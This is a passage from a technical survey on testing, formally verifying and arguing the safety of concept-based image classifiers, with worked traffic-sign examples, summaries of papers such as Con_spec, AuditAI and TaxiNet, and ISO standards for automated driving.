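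Editing the picture and the activations together can show how much of a concept's effect on the score depends on the concept direction. Suppose that turning the octagon into a circle lowers the head's score for "stop sign" from 4.0 to 1.0. The engineer then feeds in the edited picture but restores the original component along the concept direction. If the score rises to 3.2, the direction accounts for 2.2 of the 3.0 points lost, and the remaining 0.8 must come from information about the shape elsewhere in the representation. If the score stays at 1.0, the direction is irrelevant to the decision, even though the classifier uses shape.

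A program that changes the plate's shape may also blur its edge, brighten the background or distort the letters, which is why Klotz and colleagues removed failed edits by hand. Engineers can check for these side effects by measuring the other labelled factors before and after each edit. They can also include control edits that redraw the plate without changing its shape. If the control edits also change the predicted class, the classifier may be reacting to traces of the editing.

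Simple concepts such as colour are easy to edit, and *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* notes that removal can work when it can be simulated in the input. Fog is harder to edit because its density in the picture depends on each object's distance. For physical signs, photographing a few painted boards would answer many questions about shape and lettering, at least for the camera and conditions used.

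### Matching the test to the question

| Score or test | Question it addresses | Labels or changes needed | How it can be fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | Does each unit carry one factor, and does each factor have one unit? | Labels for all factors | Correlated concepts make separate units look mixed; codes hidden in small differences go unnoticed |
| Oracle impurity score | Does a concept score predict other concepts better than the true label does? | Labels for all concepts | Strong correlations hide leakage; unlabelled factors and evidence from the wrong part of the picture go unnoticed |
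| Niche impurity score | Do groups of other scores reveal a concept? | Labels for all concepts | Natural correlations raise it; it may move in the opposite direction to leakage |
| Causal alignment | Does a unit respond to one factor only, and in one direction? | Control over every factor that matters | Factors nobody changes; ranges nobody tests |
| Retention and outside accuracy | Is the concept in its subspace and nowhere else? | Labels for the concept, in separate sets | A linear probe misses nonlinear copies; results may not carry over to new data |
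| Purity and interference | Does the subspace contain a second concept, or damage it when deleted? | Labels for both concepts | A random direction scores well; the result can differ if the concepts swap roles |
| Capsule coverage and separation | Does a region contain the concept's pictures and exclude others? | Pictures with and without the concept | Coverage alone rewards huge regions; low separation may be due to the region's shape |
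| TCAV | Would a small step along the direction raise the class score? | Labels to fit the direction, plus pictures of the class | Random directions can score 1; a flat spot hides real use; the direction may contain another factor |
| Removal and insertion | Does the head's answer depend on this part of the representation? | Labels to fit the direction, plus labels for other concepts as a check | Removal can damage other features or miss a second copy; the head may react to unusual activations |
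| Image editing | Does the whole classifier respond to the concept in the picture? | Edited, rendered or repainted signs | The edit changes something else as well, or leaves traces |

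## Proving properties stated in concepts

Editing pictures and activations tests a classifier only on the cases someone tries. A proof can cover infinitely many cases if an engineer can describe them mathematically. Concept scores make this easier, because "an *octagonal* score of at least 0.8" is a simple inequality.

### A proof about three scores

Take a head that chooses between "stop sign" and "speed limit" using three concept scores, each between 0 and 1. It computes a logit (a raw class score) for each class and picks the higher one. The stop-sign logit minus the speed-limit logit is

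$$2\cdot red + 2.5\cdot octagonal - 8\cdot number.$$

The engineer wants to prove the concept property "if red and octagonal, then stop sign", counting a concept as present if its score is at least 0.8. The first two terms then add up to at least $1.6+2.0=3.6$, so the difference is at least $3.6-8\cdot number$, which is positive whenever the *number* score is below 0.45. This one-line calculation covers all such combinations of scores, including those that no picture has yet produced.

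Without a limit on *number*, the property is false. If the *number* score is 1, the difference is at most $4.5-8=-3.5$, so the head classifies every red octagon that clearly has a number on it as "speed limit". Someone could create such a sign by spraying a number onto a stop sign. The engineer has to either exclude this case from the requirement or change the head.

The proof is this short because the head receives only three named scores, as in a concept bottleneck. The head of an ordinary network also receives activations from unnamed units. Suppose it subtracts $3u$, where $u$ is the activation of one such unit and lies between 0 and 1. The difference is then only guaranteed to be at least $0.6-8\cdot number$, so the property is guaranteed only for *number* scores below 0.075. If $u$ can reach 2, the property can fail even when the *number* score is 0. A proof about named concepts therefore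 needs limits on everything else the head receives.

### A language for comparing concepts

Con_spec, the specification language of Mangal and colleagues, works with ordinary networks and has two basic statements. The first, $predict(x,c)$, is true if the classifier assigns class $c$ to picture $x$. The second, the strength predicate $con_1 > con_2$, is true if the first concept is more strongly present in the picture than the second. Engineers combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", which is enough to express if-then rules. The earlier requirement about trucks becomes

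$$predict(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears.$$

The language defines a picture as having a concept if that concept is stronger than every other concept on the list, rather than if it passes a threshold like the 0.8 in the example. Taken literally, this definition couldn't describe a stop sign as both *red* and *octagonal*, because each concept would have to be stronger than the other. Mangal and colleagues therefore usually compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the picture. For a stop sign, an engineer could require *red* and *octagonal* each to be stronger than *number*.

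A property is true or false only relative to a classifier $f$, a set of inputs $B$, and a function *rep* that gives the strength of each concept in each picture. If the property $e$ holds for every picture in $B$, they write

$$(f, rep, B) \models e.$$

The language allows any choice of *rep*, even a separate neural network, so two engineers can prove the same sentence about the same classifier but mean different things by "octagonal".

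### Concept strengths from CLIP

Mangal and colleagues compute concept strengths with CLIP, which avoids labelling pictures by hand. For each concept, they insert its name into dozens of captions, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", and average the resulting text vectors to get the concept direction $q_{con}$. The strength of a concept in a picture is the cosine similarity between $q_{con}$ and the picture's vector in CLIP's latent space.

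This would normally require a proof to include CLIP's image encoder, which is itself a large network. To avoid that, they learn an affine map, a matrix $M$ and an offset $d$, from the classifier's latent space to CLIP's. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert M f_{enc}(x) + d - g(x)\rVert^2$$

over the training pictures, where $g(x)$ is CLIP's vector for picture $x$. The strength of a concept in the classifier's representation is then

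$$rep(con)(x) = \cos\big(M f_{enc}(x)+d,\; q_{con}\big).$$

On test pictures, the map explained about 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors. The classifier may not represent the remaining information, or may represent it in a way no affine map can translate. In one case, the classifier misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the picture correctly as a plane, but classified the vector mapped from the classifier as a ship. The mapped vector thus reflected the classifier's error, which is useful to an analyst who wants to know what the classifier has represented.

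### Reducing the proof to the head

The central theorem allows the solver to ignore the feature extractor:

$$(f, rep, B)\models e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (f_{head}, \widehat{rep}, f_{enc}(B))\models e.$$

Here $f_{enc}(B)$ is the set of activation vectors that the pictures in $B$ produce, and $\widehat{rep}$ computes concept strengths directly from such a vector. The proof uses the fact that the predicted class and the concept strengths both depend on the picture only through its activation vector. Each basic statement is therefore true of a picture exactly when it is true of the picture's vector, and the same holds for statements combined with "and", "or" and "not".

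To prove that every predicted truck has stronger *wheels* than *ears*, a solver looks for a counterexample. This is a vector $z$ in the chosen region for which "truck" has the highest logit but *ears* is stronger than *wheels*. The cosines appear to make the second condition nonlinear, but both have the length of the mapped vector in the denominator. Cancelling it leaves

$$(Mz+d)\cdot\left(\frac{q_{ears}}{\lVert q_{ears}\rVert}-\frac{q_{wheels}}{\lVert q_{wheels}\rVert}\right) > 0,$$

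which is linear in $z$. The head in the experiments was also linear, so the solver needed no more than a few seconds per property. A head with several nonlinear layers would require a more powerful solver.

The remaining difficulty is describing $f_{enc}(B)$. Engineers care about realistic pictures, but no one knows a formula for the set of all such pictures or for the vectors they produce. Mangal and colleagues replace $f_{enc}(B)$ with a box that limits each unit to the range between its lowest and highest activation in a collection of pictures. A property that holds throughout the box holds for every picture whose vector lies inside, including new pictures. If the property fails, the counterexample may be a vector that no picture produces.

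### Results for trucks and cars

The case study used RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with human labels for 18 attributes such as *wheels* and *hairy*. The classifier was a ResNet18 with 512 units before its linear head and 96.73% accuracy. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gave 72 expected relations, such as *metallic* > *tail*. The ten classes together had 522 expected relations.

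They first checked how often the expected relations held on test pictures. For trucks, the rates were consistently high, except for relations involving *text*. They regard this as evidence that the concept strengths are meaningful, but a *wheels* direction that responded to vehicles in general would produce equally high rates. A stricter test would hide a truck's wheels and check whether the strength of *wheels* falls. This is feasible because RIVAL-10 marks the region of each attribute in the picture.

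For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only relations that held on more than 95% of the training pictures. They tried three kinds of box and measured the largest violation of each relation. Boxes around all pictures classified as trucks gave the largest violations. Restricting them to correctly classified pictures reduced every violation. The smallest boxes, eleven for trucks and ten for cars, were each fitted to pictures with a similar pattern of activations, and they mostly reduced the violations further.

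Three of the small boxes satisfied every relation tested, but each contained only a single point, so proving a property there is no different from testing one picture. Other boxes satisfied some relations and violated others. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. When they analysed CLIP itself as a classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every property, even in boxes that extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the class average in each dimension.

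The shape of the boxes probably accounts for many of these failures. A box drawn around two pictures with activations (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (1, 0), although the two units may always rise together in real pictures. With 512 units, a box has $2^{512}$ corners, while the training set has about 2,100 pictures per class. Limiting the differences between units as well could exclude some of the empty space, and the same solver could handle these limits because they are linear. Mangal and colleagues also suspect noise in the regions, but nobody can tell from a counterexample vector alone whether a realistic picture would produce it.

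### A valid proof about a misread sign

Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only with respect to the interpretation that *rep* gives to the concepts. The three-score example illustrates how much depends on this condition. Suppose glare makes a round speed-limit sign score 0.8 on *octagonal*. Its *red* score is 0.9, and because the glare also hides the digits, its *number* score is only 0.3. The logit difference is

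$$2\cdot 0.9+2.5\cdot 0.8-8\cdot 0.3 = 1.4,$$

so the head answers "stop sign", exactly as the proof guarantees. The proof is still valid, but the sign isn't octagonal, so the property in words doesn't apply to it and the proven answer is wrong.

The opposite error is for a stop sign to score too low for the proof to apply. In the earlier grid of conditions, fog lowered the stop sign's *red* and *octagonal* scores to 0.6. Both are below 0.8, so the proof doesn't establish whether the classifier's answer will be right. An engineer therefore needs labelled pictures taken in each condition to estimate how often other signs score at least 0.8 on *octagonal* and how often octagons score below 0.8. If none of 300 independently sampled round signs in glare reaches 0.8, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate for such signs is below about 1%. Unlike the proof about the head, this is a statistical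 estimate, and it applies only to glare.

CLIP may be a poor choice for traffic signs. In a position paper from October 2025, Dankworth and colleagues argue that it can be imprecise for terms with small visual differences, such as circles and octagons. Mangal and colleagues advise against verifying properties whose concepts CLIP represents badly. An engineer could replace CLIP's text vectors with directions fitted to labelled signs, since the theorem only requires concept strengths to depend on the picture through the classifier's activations.

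Errors in the feature extractor are also common. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) examined the same ResNet18 on RIVAL-10. It misclassified 163 test pictures, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For these 145, they mapped each ResNet18 activation vector into CLIP's latent space and let CLIP classify it. If CLIP's answer was now wrong, they attributed the error to the feature extractor, and if it was still right, they attributed the error to the head. By this measure, the feature extractor caused 61 errors and the head 84. A better head could at most compensate for the feature extractor's errors, because the representation already resembles another class.

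To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged parts of the network. When they randomised a few neurons in every convolutional layer, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the feature extractor and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 errors to the feature extractor and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged a single block inside the feature extractor, it attributed only 1,183 errors to the feature extractor and 3,064 to the head. The split of 61 to 84 is therefore a rough estimate.

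### Rules with degrees of truth

Checking a property on individual pictures is easier than proving it for a region. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic and Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) add concept outputs to a trained network without changing the network, then evaluate logical rules on the extended network's outputs. When they applied this to object detectors, broken rules helped to reveal detection errors. This verification covers only the pictures the method receives and does not prove that the rules hold for other pictures.

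Fuzzy logic is useful here because network outputs are rarely exactly 0 or 1. It replaces "and" with a function called a t-norm, which combines degrees of truth. If *red* is 0.9 and *octagonal* is 0.8, three common t-norms give different values for "red and octagonal":

| t-norm | Formula for "$a$ and $b$" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $a\cdot b$ | 0.72 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\ a+b-1)$ | 0.70 |
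| Gödel | $\min(a,b)$ | 0.80 |

Suppose the classifier's confidence in "stop sign" is 0.3. With Gödel's version, the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" has a truth value of 0.3, so an engineer who requires at least 0.5 would report a violation. Because the choice of t-norm and threshold can determine whether a borderline picture passes, both belong in the specification with the definitions of the concepts.

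### Searching for pictures that break a rule

An engineer can search for a violation instead of waiting for one. Dankworth and colleagues start with a correctly handled picture and look for a small change to its pixels that makes the rule false. The truth value of a fuzzy rule has a gradient almost everywhere, so they can use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the error and keeps the total change within a limit. Unlike an ordinary attack on a stop sign, which only has to change the predicted class, an attack on the rule must also keep *red* and *octagonal* high.

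With this extra condition, every class output that breaks "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" would also count as a success for an ordinary attack on "stop sign", so the set of successful class outputs is the same size or smaller. This small theorem doesn't show that the search is faster or that its results are more realistic. A failed search also doesn't prove that the property holds, since the search may have missed a counterexample.

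A successful search proves that a counterexample exists according to the concept probes, but the fault may lie in a probe. If an attacked picture shows a grey octagon but the probe still detects *red*, the rule fails even though "not a stop sign" may be a reasonable answer. Dankworth and colleagues expected in 2025 that concept outputs would often be easier to attack than the logic connecting them to the class. An engineer therefore needs to inspect each counterexample before deciding whether to repair the probe or the classifier.

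In the 2026 experiments, Dankworth and colleagues used these attacked pictures for further training. They compared ordinary PGD, attacks that break the rules, and a control in which the attacks make the rules *more* true. The table gives F1 scores on the original pictures, averaged over five runs, for the networks from the earlier experiment with coloured rectangles in GTSRB.

| Network | No retraining | Ordinary PGD | Rule-breaking attacks | Control |
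|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

Almost all of the improvement came from retraining on attacked pictures of any kind. Attacking the rules added at most 0.02, and for ResNet-8 the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the vision transformer, where the gain of 0.013 exceeds the standard deviation of about 0.008. A small rectangle is an easy shortcut to disrupt, and Dankworth and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would be larger for more realistic shortcuts.

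Ordinary PGD training protected better against PGD attacks than training on rule-breaking attacks did. On pictures attacked with PGD, the vision transformer from the shortcut experiment scored 0.885 after PGD training and 0.676 after training on rule-breaking attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, some VGG-16 runs with rule-breaking attacks failed to converge. All of these scores come from particular test pictures and attacks, so they don't guarantee how the models will behave on others.

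The concept probes also stayed fixed while the rest of the network changed. The 2025 position paper warned that retraining could destroy the concept outputs. An engineer should therefore test the *octagonal* probe again after retraining, since the rule holds trivially if the probe no longer detects octagons.

### Comparing concept patterns at run time

A counterexample search takes place before deployment, while a run-time check examines each new picture. Hu and colleagues calculate all 324 pairwise comparisons between the 18 RIVAL-10 attributes, each giving 0 or 1. They then compare this pattern with two stored patterns for the predicted class, one from correct classifications and one from errors. The system raises an alarm if the new pattern overlaps more with the error pattern. The check requires only the classifier and its affine map, so CLIP's image encoder doesn't have to run in the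 car.

They used 75% of the test pictures to build the stored patterns and the rest to evaluate them. Against one form of the PGD attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the check detected 67.8% of attacks and correctly passed 79.2% of clean pictures. Against a second attack, FGSM, it detected 74.0% of attacks and passed 94.3% of clean pictures. It detected only 9.7% of attacks from another form of PGD, but those attacks rarely fooled the classifier. The evaluation used the threshold that gave the highest detection accuracy, so performance on new data may be lower.

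The results for ordinary misclassifications are inconsistent. The detection rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, and the introduction gives a figure of about 80%, but the table's total is 16.3%, which is lower than every class rate and so can't be their average. The individual rates are also imprecise, because a quarter of the 163 errors is only about 41 pictures, spread over ten classes. For horses and similar animals, the check detected half the errors but accepted only 7.7% of the correctly classified pictures, so a driver would soon ignore its alarms.

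Using the concepts this way can reveal suspicious pictures that a proof doesn't cover, such as a stop sign with unusually low scores, but it can't reliably catch a misread concept when the scores form a normal pattern. The round sign in glare has high *red* and *octagonal* scores and a low *number* score, so it might also pass the check as an ordinary stop sign.

### Certificates from repeated votes

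For a large nonlinear classifier, an exact proof may be impractical even if the region is precisely defined. Randomised smoothing offers a different kind of guarantee. It adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy version, and returns the class with the most votes. If one class wins by a large margin, a theorem guarantees that the same class will win for every input within a certain distance. The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, which may classify an input differently from the original classifier.

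Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use this method to compare concept bottlenecks with ordinary classifiers. They add an internal layer of concepts to a generator, a network that turns a vector of random numbers into an image. They can then vary the random vector or switch individual concepts on and off before the generator produces the image.

For changes to the random vector, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the second most common has $p_B$, the answer stays the same within the radius

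$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding position on the standard bell curve. With $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is about 0.13. This is a distance between vectors of random numbers, so it has no direct translation into metres of visibility in fog.

For changes to the concepts, each concept flips with the same probability $\rho$. With 15 concepts and $\rho=0.1$, an average of 1.5 concepts flip per sample. The certificate gives the number of concepts that can flip, in any combination, without changing the vote.

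The vote probabilities aren't known exactly, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them from 1,000 samples per input and calculate cautious bounds. Each certificate holds with at least 95% confidence. If 200 pictures are certified, up to 10 certificates could be wrong on average, although the cautious bounds usually make errors rarer. The certificates cover neighbourhoods of generated pictures, and the experiments used only pictures on which the bottleneck and the ordinary classifier agreed. Results for real photographs could differ.

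Naming the concepts doesn't by itself make a classifier robust. On generated bird images, the ordinary ResNet-50 generally had larger certified radii for changes to the random vector than the bottleneck built on the same network, and the bottleneck's certificates for concept flips were similar or smaller. Under deliberate attacks on these images, the bottleneck was more robust than the ResNet-50 to changes in the random vector but less robust to changes in the concepts. On the original ten RIVAL-10 classes, both classifiers did so well that the certificates hardly distinguished them.

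A larger certified radius for concept flips isn't always better. A classifier that still answered "stop sign" after the octagon became a circle and the word STOP became a number would be stable but wrong. An engineer who wants to certify a classifier against concept flips should separate the concepts that define the class from those that shouldn't matter. Zhang and colleagues don't make this distinction, so their radius measures stability rather than whether the classifier meets a requirement such as "if red and octagonal, then stop sign".

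### Proving properties in a generator's latent space

A generator can also define the region that an exact proof covers. AuditAI, the method in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021), gives a classifier and a generative model a shared latent space. An engineer chooses a variation in this space, such as the angle of a face to the camera, and specifies what the classifier must achieve over a range of that variation. AuditAI also trains the classifier so that these specifications are easier to certify. Its tests covered chest X-rays, faces, ImageNet classes and towers.

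Such a proof can pass ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. In the three-score example, if *red* and *octagonal* range from 0.8 to 1 and *number* ranges from 0 to 0.4, the logit difference lies between $3.6-3.2=0.4$ and $4.5-0=4.5$. It is always positive, so the class can't change in this region. In a deep network, the ranges usually become too wide from layer to layer, so the calculation can fail to prove a true property.

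AuditAI's proof covers the latent vectors in the chosen range. The claim that this range corresponds to particular camera angles depends on the generator and on checks of its pictures. If the generator also changes the lighting whenever it turns a face, the proof covers combined changes in angle and lighting. If the generator can't draw sun glare, no range in its latent space covers glare. Separating the factors matters as much here as it does for Con_spec, but here it determines which pictures the proof covers.

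### Separate bounds for bright and dark scenes

A single proof covering all conditions can overstate the risk in good conditions and understate it in bad ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by analysing each condition separately. One of its examples is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that uses pictures of a taxiway to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A controller steers the aircraft using these estimates. TaxiNet's heading estimates were 91.25% accurate on bright pictures but only 53.87% on dark ones.

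Watson and colleagues divide distances and headings into a few steps. For each true position and each lighting condition, they count how often the network gives each possible estimate. The resulting shares define a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next position depend only on the current one. They can then calculate the exact probability of straying too far from the centreline without analysing any of the network's layers.

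The next table shows the worst-case probability over two periods of 20 time steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 0.9.

| First period | Second period | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one. An engineer who saw only the pooled result might reject the system for daytime use, where it works fairly well, without realising how badly it performs in the dark.

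The order of light and dark periods may not be known in advance. Watson and colleagues prove a rule for this case. Suppose that, from any starting distribution in a certain set, every kind of period causes an error with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and otherwise ends with a distribution in the same set. Then the probability of an error in $k$ periods, in any order, is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

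With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 20 periods, the limit is about 18%. The true probability may be much lower, because the rule uses the worst case for every period.

The calculations are exact for the Markov chain, but its probabilities are estimates from a finite set of pictures. The chain also treats the network's errors at successive steps as independent once the true position is known. Consecutive camera pictures look alike, so a network that makes an error on one dark picture will probably make the same error on the next. Repeated errors in one direction could push the aircraft further off course than the model predicts. An engineer could check for such errors by testing the network on recorded sequences instead of single pictures.

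Watson and colleagues divide the data by lighting, so the network doesn't need a unit for darkness. If a sign classifier has such a unit, an engineer can apply the same idea to the head. Suppose the logit difference from the first example also has the term $-1.5\cdot dark$. Stop signs have *number* scores of up to 0.35 in bright scenes, where *dark* is at most 0.2, and up to 0.2 in darker scenes, where *dark* can reach 1.

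| Region | Limit on *number* | Limit on *dark* | Smallest logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.35 | 0.2 | $3.6-2.8-0.3=0.5$ |
| Dark | 0.2 | 1 | $3.6-1.6-1.5=0.5$ |
| Both in one box | 0.35 | 1 | $3.6-2.8-1.5=-0.7$ |

The two separate proofs succeed, but the proof for a single box fails because the box includes dark scenes with the higher *number* score, a combination that doesn't occur. The separate proofs cover all the stop signs with high enough *red* and *octagonal* scores if the limits for each lighting condition are correct. The engineer has to estimate those limits from pictures, and a condition monitor has to detect when the light falls outside the range they cover.

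## Using the results in a safety argument

A proof about the head, a test of the *octagonal* score and a fog alarm each cover part of the requirement that a car recognise stop signs. To show that the three together are enough, engineers write a safety argument, a structured case that links claims about a system's safety to evidence.

### Claims, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top node is a goal, which is a claim such as "the sign classifier meets its safety requirements within its ODD". A strategy explains how this goal splits into smaller ones, for example one for each possible source of error. The splitting continues until a test result, proof or review, called a solution in GSN, can support each goal directly. Side nodes record context, such as the definition of the ODD, and assumptions, such as working camera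 hardware. A reviewer can use the tree to find unsupported claims, though the tree itself adds no evidence.

*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) uses an argument tree that Burton and Herd proposed for systems trained on labelled examples. Its five sub-goals concern the specification, the data, the design, the measured performance and the handling of problems in operation. A table of concepts for each class can make the specification more precise, tests of single concepts can add to the performance evidence, and a monitor can check concept scores while the car is moving. When the classifier fails, the scores can help engineers find the cause.

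A result in the tree must also be good evidence for its claim. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) lists three conditions for this: the method must in theory measure what the claim requires, it must be known to work, and engineers must have applied it correctly. An accuracy of 99% for *octagonal* on GTSRB fails the first condition, since a detector for the word STOP would score just as well.

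### What the car standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as built but perform too poorly for their surroundings, such as a sign classifier in fog. According to Costa de Araujo and colleagues, ISO 26262 requires an argument that the system is functionally safe, and ISO 21448 requires an argument that wrong outputs from the machine-learning component won't lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published at the end of 2024, requires an argument that shows, with sufficient confidence, that an AI function meets its assigned safety requirements.

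The requirements in this summary don't include interpretable representations, so an engineer could try to meet them with an ordinary network and enough other evidence. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, has sections on categories of evidence, quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and refined safety requirements for supervised learning. Concept tests would fit under these headings, but the headings don't mention them specifically.

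ISO 26262 is under revision. In June 2026, the catalogue entry for its software part, ISO's *Road vehicles*, listed a third edition, which will replace the 2018 edition, at the enquiry stage, when ISO's members review a draft. According to DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards body is also preparing a new edition of the part on safety management. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL predicted that the new edition would be released in 2027 at the earliest and would adapt the software part to machine learning.

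### A safety case for roadwork signs

Costa de Araujo and colleagues wrote their safety argument for a motorway assistant that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is missing such a sign. They trained a concept bottleneck on GTSRB with 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. To prevent leakage, they rounded every concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. They asked how much the bottleneck reduces performance, how the concepts affect the predicted class and whether this can improve safety, and how the safety argument benefits.

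| Average of 50 runs | Concept bottleneck | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% |
| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% |

The bottleneck made almost three times as many errors as the standard network. Its recall for roadwork signs (the share it found) was about two percentage points lower on average. The best bottleneck missed only one roadwork sign, but it was chosen from 50 runs by its test results, so it looks better than it would on new pictures. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to the rounded scores and expect more tuning to reduce the gap.

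For the second question, they counted how often the concepts and the class were right on the 12,630 test pictures.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues interpret the zero as evidence that the model's concepts and classes are coherent, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it shows only that the head handles 43 inputs correctly, one for each class. Every picture of a class has the same concept labels, and the head receives only rounded scores, so all correctly read pictures of a class give the head the same input. The zero doesn't show that the feature extractor found *triangular* in the outline of the sign instead of inferring it from the class, as in the earlier example of the crows. Costa de Araujo and colleagues list correlated concepts as a threat to their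 results.

They are more worried about the 57 pictures where the model got the class right but a concept wrong, because the concepts then don't properly explain the answer. In one case, the model detected a red border on a grey-and-white sign that ends an 80 km/h limit, but still classified the sign correctly. However, tolerating one misread concept can also be an advantage, and Heidemann and colleagues aimed for this tolerance in their modular design.

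Costa de Araujo and colleagues connected the concepts to the safety argument by refining the requirement "Roadwork signs shall be detected". They required a minimum precision and recall for the class, then added four requirements for the recall of *white*, *red border*, *triangular* and the construction symbol on roadwork signs. They left the minimum values open and didn't report the recall of the four concepts, so the paper shows how to specify this evidence but doesn't provide it.

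The proposed monitor checks simple rules, such as exactly one main colour, exactly one shape and at most one border colour. When the model mistook a partly shaded priority-road sign for "no entry", it detected neither a main colour nor a shape, so the monitor would have raised an alarm. But two other reported errors satisfy every rule. In the missed roadwork sign, the model overlooked only the symbol, and the remaining white triangle with a red border correctly describes a yield sign. In a badly degraded picture of an ice warning, it detected a round blue sign with an arrow, which correctly describes a "keep right" sign.

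Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose measuring the severity of an error by the number of wrong concepts (the Hamming distance). This can help engineers find badly degraded pictures, but it doesn't measure how dangerous an error is. The distance is 7 for the ice warning, 3 for the priority-road sign and only 1 for the missed roadwork sign, even though that is the error the safety requirement is meant to prevent. The harmless mistake about the red border also has a distance of 1.

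The list of wrong concepts is more useful because it shows that roadwork and yield signs differ by only one concept. Heidemann and colleagues had found and fixed this weakness in their own concept table.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues answer the third question by claiming that concepts support four of the five sub-goals: specification, design, performance and operation. Their case is strongest for specification, where the concept table lists what distinguishes the classes. For operation, they show that the rules catch one error, but they don't report how many of the 285 misclassified pictures the rules would catch or how many correct answers the rules would reject. They also caution that concepts are harder to define for pedestrians than for traffic signs.

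### Enforcing concepts during training

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) make the use of sensible concepts a separate goal. They argue that the methods recommended in ISO 26262 rarely detect the systematic faults of neural networks, and that images vary too much for testing alone to be enough. Their tree of safety goals therefore requires a network to perform safely on a representative test set, withstand small disturbances, and use the correct concepts and relations. For example, a classifier for speed-limit signs must be able to detect digits and tell them apart.

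Schwalbe and Schels propose that engineers list the concepts a task needs, write rules with them, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", and use a solver to check whether the network follows the rules. If the network breaks a rule, engineers retrain it with counterexamples and an extra loss. They also suggest removing weak connections and splitting the trained network where it represents known concepts, so that engineers can assess smaller parts. Modular concept models, by contrast, have separate parts from the start.

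Unlike a bottleneck, this approach leaves the rest of the representation available to the head. Schwalbe and Schels infer from other studies that enforcing concepts need not reduce accuracy. But because the head can rely on other information, further evidence is needed that the network *uses* the essential concepts. For this, they suggest the derivative along the concept direction, which has the weaknesses described earlier for TCAV.

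Schwalbe and Schels's experiment tested only whether they could find concepts in a trained network. They took a classifier for 15 kinds of traffic sign, with 98.2% accuracy, and trained detectors for digits on its third convolutional layer. For the digit 3, the best detector's predicted area had an average intersection over union of 0.473 with the true area. For two equally large areas, that value means about 64% of each overlaps the other. They didn't enforce any concepts or rules, so the experiment doesn't test the central part of their argument.

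### Reviewers who like similar pictures

Reviewers also have to interpret the evidence correctly, and some of it may be sets of pictures, such as those that most activate an *octagonal* unit. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people can distinguish useful generality from error in such sets. In the study, 33 novices judged a simulated AI system that classified scenes near railway tracks as dangerous or not. With each decision, they saw five picture snippets that supposedly showed what the system had recognised, and they rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

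The table shows the five kinds of snippets for a picture of a person walking on the tracks. The ratings are averages over all six types of scene in the study.

| Snippets | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| People with similar clothing, no tracks | 31.9 |

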